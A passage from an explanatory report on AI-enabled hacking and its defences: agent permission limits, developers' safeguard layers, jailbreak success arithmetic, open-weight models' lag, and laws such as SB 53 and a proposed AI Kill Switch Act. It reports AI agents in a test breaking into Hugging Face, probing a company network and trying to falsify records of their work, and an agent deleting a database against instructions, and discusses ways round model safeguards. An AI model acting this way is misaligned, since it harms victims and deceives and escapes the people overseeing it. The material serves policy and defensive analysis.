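These measures can require many staff and delay other work. In the months before the incidents, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and temporarily stopped developing most new features. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. Cathedral's agents still got into some of Anthropic's business systems in October but apparently did not reach the weights, which is the kind of limit that separating systems should provide.

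### Do tight limits make agents useless?

People use agents to save time, so a company that restricts them heavily might lose the benefit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approving every action.

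People remove limits that are too irritating, so a strict rule can be worse than a looser one they would leave in place. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

The invoice agent would still be very useful with every limit in place. If an employee needs ten minutes to read, match and pay an invoice, 60 invoices a day take ten hours. With the agent, an employee only has to approve invoices over $500. If 40 of the 60 are over that limit and each approval takes a minute, the employee spends 40 minutes a day on invoices instead of ten hours.

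Approving 40 payments a day is enough to cause fatigue. The company could raise the threshold to $5,000, so that the employee sees only about five payments a day and reads them properly. But if the company also lets the agent make more payments below the threshold, a hijacked agent could send out the full $200,000 in amounts that nobody checks. A daily cap of perhaps $60,000 on unapproved payments would be a reasonable compromise.

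Companies can also ask people for approval less often by sorting actions according to how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that always blocks the most dangerous actions, automatically allows the low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. Nuro built a similar system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

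Making an action reversible is often better still. If a cloud provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours, an agent can clean up files without asking permission, and after a mistake the company spends an afternoon restoring its records instead of losing them.

The objection is strongest for work that nobody can specify in advance, such as repairing a failed system at night. An agent may then need broad access to the most important systems, and waiting for approval prolongs the outage. Companies can grant that access for an hour and withdraw it automatically, but during that hour they rely mainly on the model's judgement, the automatic reviewer and good backups.

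### Limits that an attacker's agent never meets

These measures restrict only an organisation's own agents. A thief who runs ARTEX sets no spending limit and doesn't require anyone to approve its actions, so only the victim's ordinary defences can stop it.

Some of these measures also defend against intruders. A database that blocks deletions from a certain credential will block them whoever holds it, and separated networks and automatic isolation can slow down any intruder. But permission requests and short lists of tools exist only in the harness of the company's own agent, so they don't restrict an attacker who uses a different harness.

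The manufacturer in the example could therefore limit the loss its agent can cause to $10,000 and still risk losing $30 million. If its finance director can borrow from the bank and make payments of any size, an attacker's agent will look for the director's credentials and ignore the invoice agent. AI-driven attacks often reach such accounts by exploiting several small mistakes together, so the FBI advises organisations to start with the weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems, even if each looks minor by itself.

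## How developers and governments limit dangerous use

A criminal who runs attacks through a commercial model has to get past the developer's safeguards as well as the victim's defences. The developer can filter requests and answers, close the criminal's account, and train the model to refuse. These measures make misuse slower and riskier, but not impossible. They also can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers, and the best of those models are only a few months behind the best commercial ones.

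### The layers around a commercial model

Suppose someone asks GPT-6 Astra to break into a hospital's network. OpenAI described its protections shortly before it released the model in September 2026. The request would have to get through several layers:

1. The model may refuse, because OpenAI trained it to turn down harmful hacking requests.
2. Classifiers check the conversation and can block it. Some of them examine the model's internal calculations, which may reveal an attack that the wording hides.
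3. Monitoring looks across a user's conversations, since an attacker may spread a forbidden task over several of them. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk also get stricter limits.
4. OpenAI looks for abuse afterwards and can cut off the people responsible.

The last layer, banning accounts, often comes too late to protect the first victims. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign, but the hackers had already broken into several organisations.

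Developers also reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for people they have vetted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI describes this programme, Project Glasswing, as an initiative of more than $100 million. OpenAI planned to give access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Both companies want defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

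Safeguards work only when they are switched on. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it had turned them off for the test. Someone who stole a model's weights could also run the model without safeguards.

### What a refusal rate measures

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to help with something its safeguards should block. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Attackers can try again after a refusal, so their overall chance of failing against Astra may be lower than 91.5%.

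If each attempt to jailbreak Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have a 51% chance of at least one success after 8 attempts and a 90% chance after 26. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker would need only 5 attempts for a 90% chance. By this measure Astra is about five times as hard to jailbreak, but an attacker might still be able to make 26 attempts in an afternoon.

Real attempts are not independent. The 8.5% might mean that about one technique in twelve works nearly every time and the others never do. In that case, someone who learned a working technique from another attacker would succeed at once. This is why OpenAI regularly retests old jailbreaks and has a team on call at all hours to deal with new ones.

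Other things favour the developer. The classifiers may catch requests that the model fails to refuse, and every refused request may draw attention to the account. Suppose each refusal has a 20% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is

0.085 ÷ (0.085 + 0.915 × 0.2) ≈ 32%

With five accounts, it rises to about 85%. Bans are therefore only as useful as new accounts are hard to get.

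One successful jailbreak is not enough to complete an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours to take over Zero Energy, and an attacker using the public version would have to avoid the safeguards throughout. But an attacker can also ask for parts of the work that look harmless on their own, and a test made up of obviously forbidden requests would not measure whether the safeguards stop those.

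The best independent evidence is about a year old. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI said it had found weaknesses in every system it tested. However, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. AISI also found that the strength of safeguards varied greatly between models, so an attacker can choose one with weaker safeguards.

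If jailbreaking an AI system took a week's work, that would deter most casual criminals but not a state's hackers. Safeguards therefore work best against unskilled people, who also gain the most ability from an AI agent. Safeguards become less effective against them if a skilled person sells or publishes a working jailbreak.

### When filters block defenders

Filters can also hinder people responding to an attack, such as Hugging Face's investigators in July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the filters on Claude Opus and Claude Fable could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on their own machines, so they did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

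OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. A company that applies only after a break-in may lose time, so defenders need to arrange access in advance.

Filters will inevitably block some legitimate requests because attackers are rare. Suppose a model gets a million security questions a day, 1,000 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of blocked requests would be legitimate. A looser filter would block fewer legitimate requests but let more attackers through.

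OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder users more at launch than it ultimately wants. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

Vetting reduces this problem because the developer can make filters much looser for users it has good reason to trust. It works less well for small organisations. A large bank probably has staff who can apply to Daybreak and use what they get, but a water utility with three operators probably doesn't.

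The head start that vetting gives defenders can also be short. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that defenders' lead was disappearing faster than expected. But Epoch AI notes that sceptics have cited the lack of a cyber catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release as evidence that the fears were exaggerated. This is some evidence that a developer can release such a model widely, with safeguards, without immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen without safeguards.

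### Open-weight models

An open-weight model loses most of these protections as soon as someone downloads it. The developer can't monitor the user, close an account or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its trained refusals easily.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

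The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

At that time, open-weight models had not matched the sudden improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. NIST tested whether Kimi K3, made by Moonshot AI in Beijing, could turn known flaws into working exploits. In 41 cases, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running its own code on the target. The best models did so in 20 cases on average.

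Moonshot's next model did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives some of the scores:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
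|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Finished in 2 of 10 attempts |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Finished once | Came close but never finished |
| Zero Energy | Never finished | Never finished |

These results can't show which model is better, because a model that succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks.

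The models' safeguards differed much more than their skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and each success cost about $42. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI tested Kimi as Moonshot had released it, but tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. A member of the public can therefore get the performance that AISI measured from Kimi, but to get it from Mythos 5 they would have to gain access to the model and then defeat its safeguards.

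### How much time the lag gives defenders

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so defenders had about five months between the two releases. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra should appear between January and April 2027. Britain's NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. The lag has changed before, and AISI does not claim to know whether it will change again.

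A five-month head start gives a browser maker enough time to find many flaws with a closed model and send users the repairs, but plants that keep the same controllers for decades need much longer. It also does little for forgotten servers and unrecorded modems, which nobody maintains. Attackers using ARTEX have mostly exploited that kind of neglect, so the head start helps least where many current attacks succeed.

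Openness also has benefits. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular jobs, low cost and some kinds of safety research that require access to the weights. A provider also can't change or withdraw a model that users have already downloaded, which matters to defenders outside the United States. In June, according to Martin, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. A foreign security team that depended on Mythos could have lost an important tool with little warning, but it would have kept any copy of GLM it had downloaded.

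Many of these benefits don't require a model that can take over a network. GLM 5.2 was good enough to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, even though it was months behind the most advanced models. The case for openness is therefore strong for most models and weakest for those with the most dangerous hacking skills. Defenders need such models to find flaws before attackers do, but developers can give vetted defenders access without releasing the models to everyone.

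It is less clear how anyone could limit dangerous use of models whose weights are public. A Western government can restrict its own developers, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and copies spread quickly. AISI thinks that measures in training, auditing and access could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially together, but that none guarantees safety.

### What governments require of developers

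California's SB 53 is the main American law in force. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these companies must

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model;
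- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies. The law doesn't let California block a release or shut down a model. According to its own text, smaller developers or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

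OpenAI's compliance with the publication duty is already in dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing Astra without risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Only a court could settle this allegation.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York's law is not yet in force.

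The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which the law firm Steptoe considers the closest parallel to SB 53, have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the EU AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model from the European market, so its powers go well beyond California's.

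Under a voluntary White House accord signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The deadline for both is 31 December, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before there is an agreed standard to check against. A bill that six members of the House of Representatives proposed in July would make independent audits compulsory and have the Department of Commerce accredit the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

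Governments can also act without a new AI law, as they did with the June export order. Informal pressure may work too. On 8 December, Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Martin reports that this followed accounts of the US National Security Agency pressing AI companies to curb such research. Like a filter, the ban will also affect people who test encryption to improve it.

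### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, someone would have to reintroduce it.

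The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. They would have 15 days to report any of these events:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
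- it hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring;
- it escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

After such an event, the Department of Homeland Security could order the developer to restrict the model or shut it down. The developer could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

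Shutting down a model can also cause harm. If 100,000 companies each lost $1,000 an hour without a model they relied on, ten hours would cost them $1 billion. The bill would require the department to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. Suspending one attacker's accounts would do far less damage than switching off the model for everyone.

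The department may also act too slowly to stop a short attack. It would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult other officials before giving an order, and some ARTEX intrusions took under three hours. A developer that monitors its own accounts is more likely to stop an overnight campaign, though a government order could stop one that lasts for weeks.

A government order could not recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. For example, Moonshot could stop running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, but every downloaded copy would keep working.

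### Which rules would have covered the incidents of 2026

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. The law requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but the law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

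OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because the agents were taking a test. A regulator could reply that the test was designed to elicit hacking, but the agents also tried to falsify records of their work. The legal research group LawAI says it is "far from clear" that the attack was reportable. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law isn't intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of them triggered the law.

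Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the law should have covered the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI now also wants a stronger law, with rules that go beyond reporting.

The Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, because it covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Agents that have reached the open internet are arguably no longer part of red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still apply. The bill also covers only models that a company offers to others, and nearly all the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model.

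The bill might cover the PocketOS case, in which an agent doing ordinary work deleted a company's database against its instructions. The damage was nowhere near $100 million, but this could be a loss of control under the bill if deleting a live database counts as a "high-stakes context".

The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, comes closer to covering the Hugging Face attack. Its text counts loss of control of a model as an incident even if nobody gets hurt (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from adding their own duties in areas such as incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

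| Rule | Status in December 2026 | The Hugging Face attack | Attacks that use open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Probably not reportable | Reportable only if the harm is catastrophic |
| EU rules | In force, and enforceable since August | Possibly reportable for GPT-5.6 Sol, but enforcement had not begun | The Commission can restrict sales but can't recall copies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Probably excluded as testing | A shutdown can't reach copies |
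| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Probably reportable as loss of control | Reportable if the harm is catastrophic |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed too late, though an audit might have found the weak isolation | Covers six American companies |

Even a law that clearly covered the attack might not have prevented it. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, one day after discovering it, so a 15-day deadline would not have led it to do so sooner. A report would have been more useful on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff found agents probing the company's internal network. If a law had required a report of that near miss within 15 days, it would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents broke into Hugging Face. To help in a case like this, a rule would have to cover near misses, set a deadline of a day or two, and send the report to someone able to act on it.

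Lieu is drafting another bill, on testing and disclosure, and plans to release it by the end of the year. It would set minimum federal requirements that states could strengthen, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026). Lieu expects more hearings and votes on AI once Democrats control the House in January, though any bill would still need the Senate's approval and normally the president's signature.
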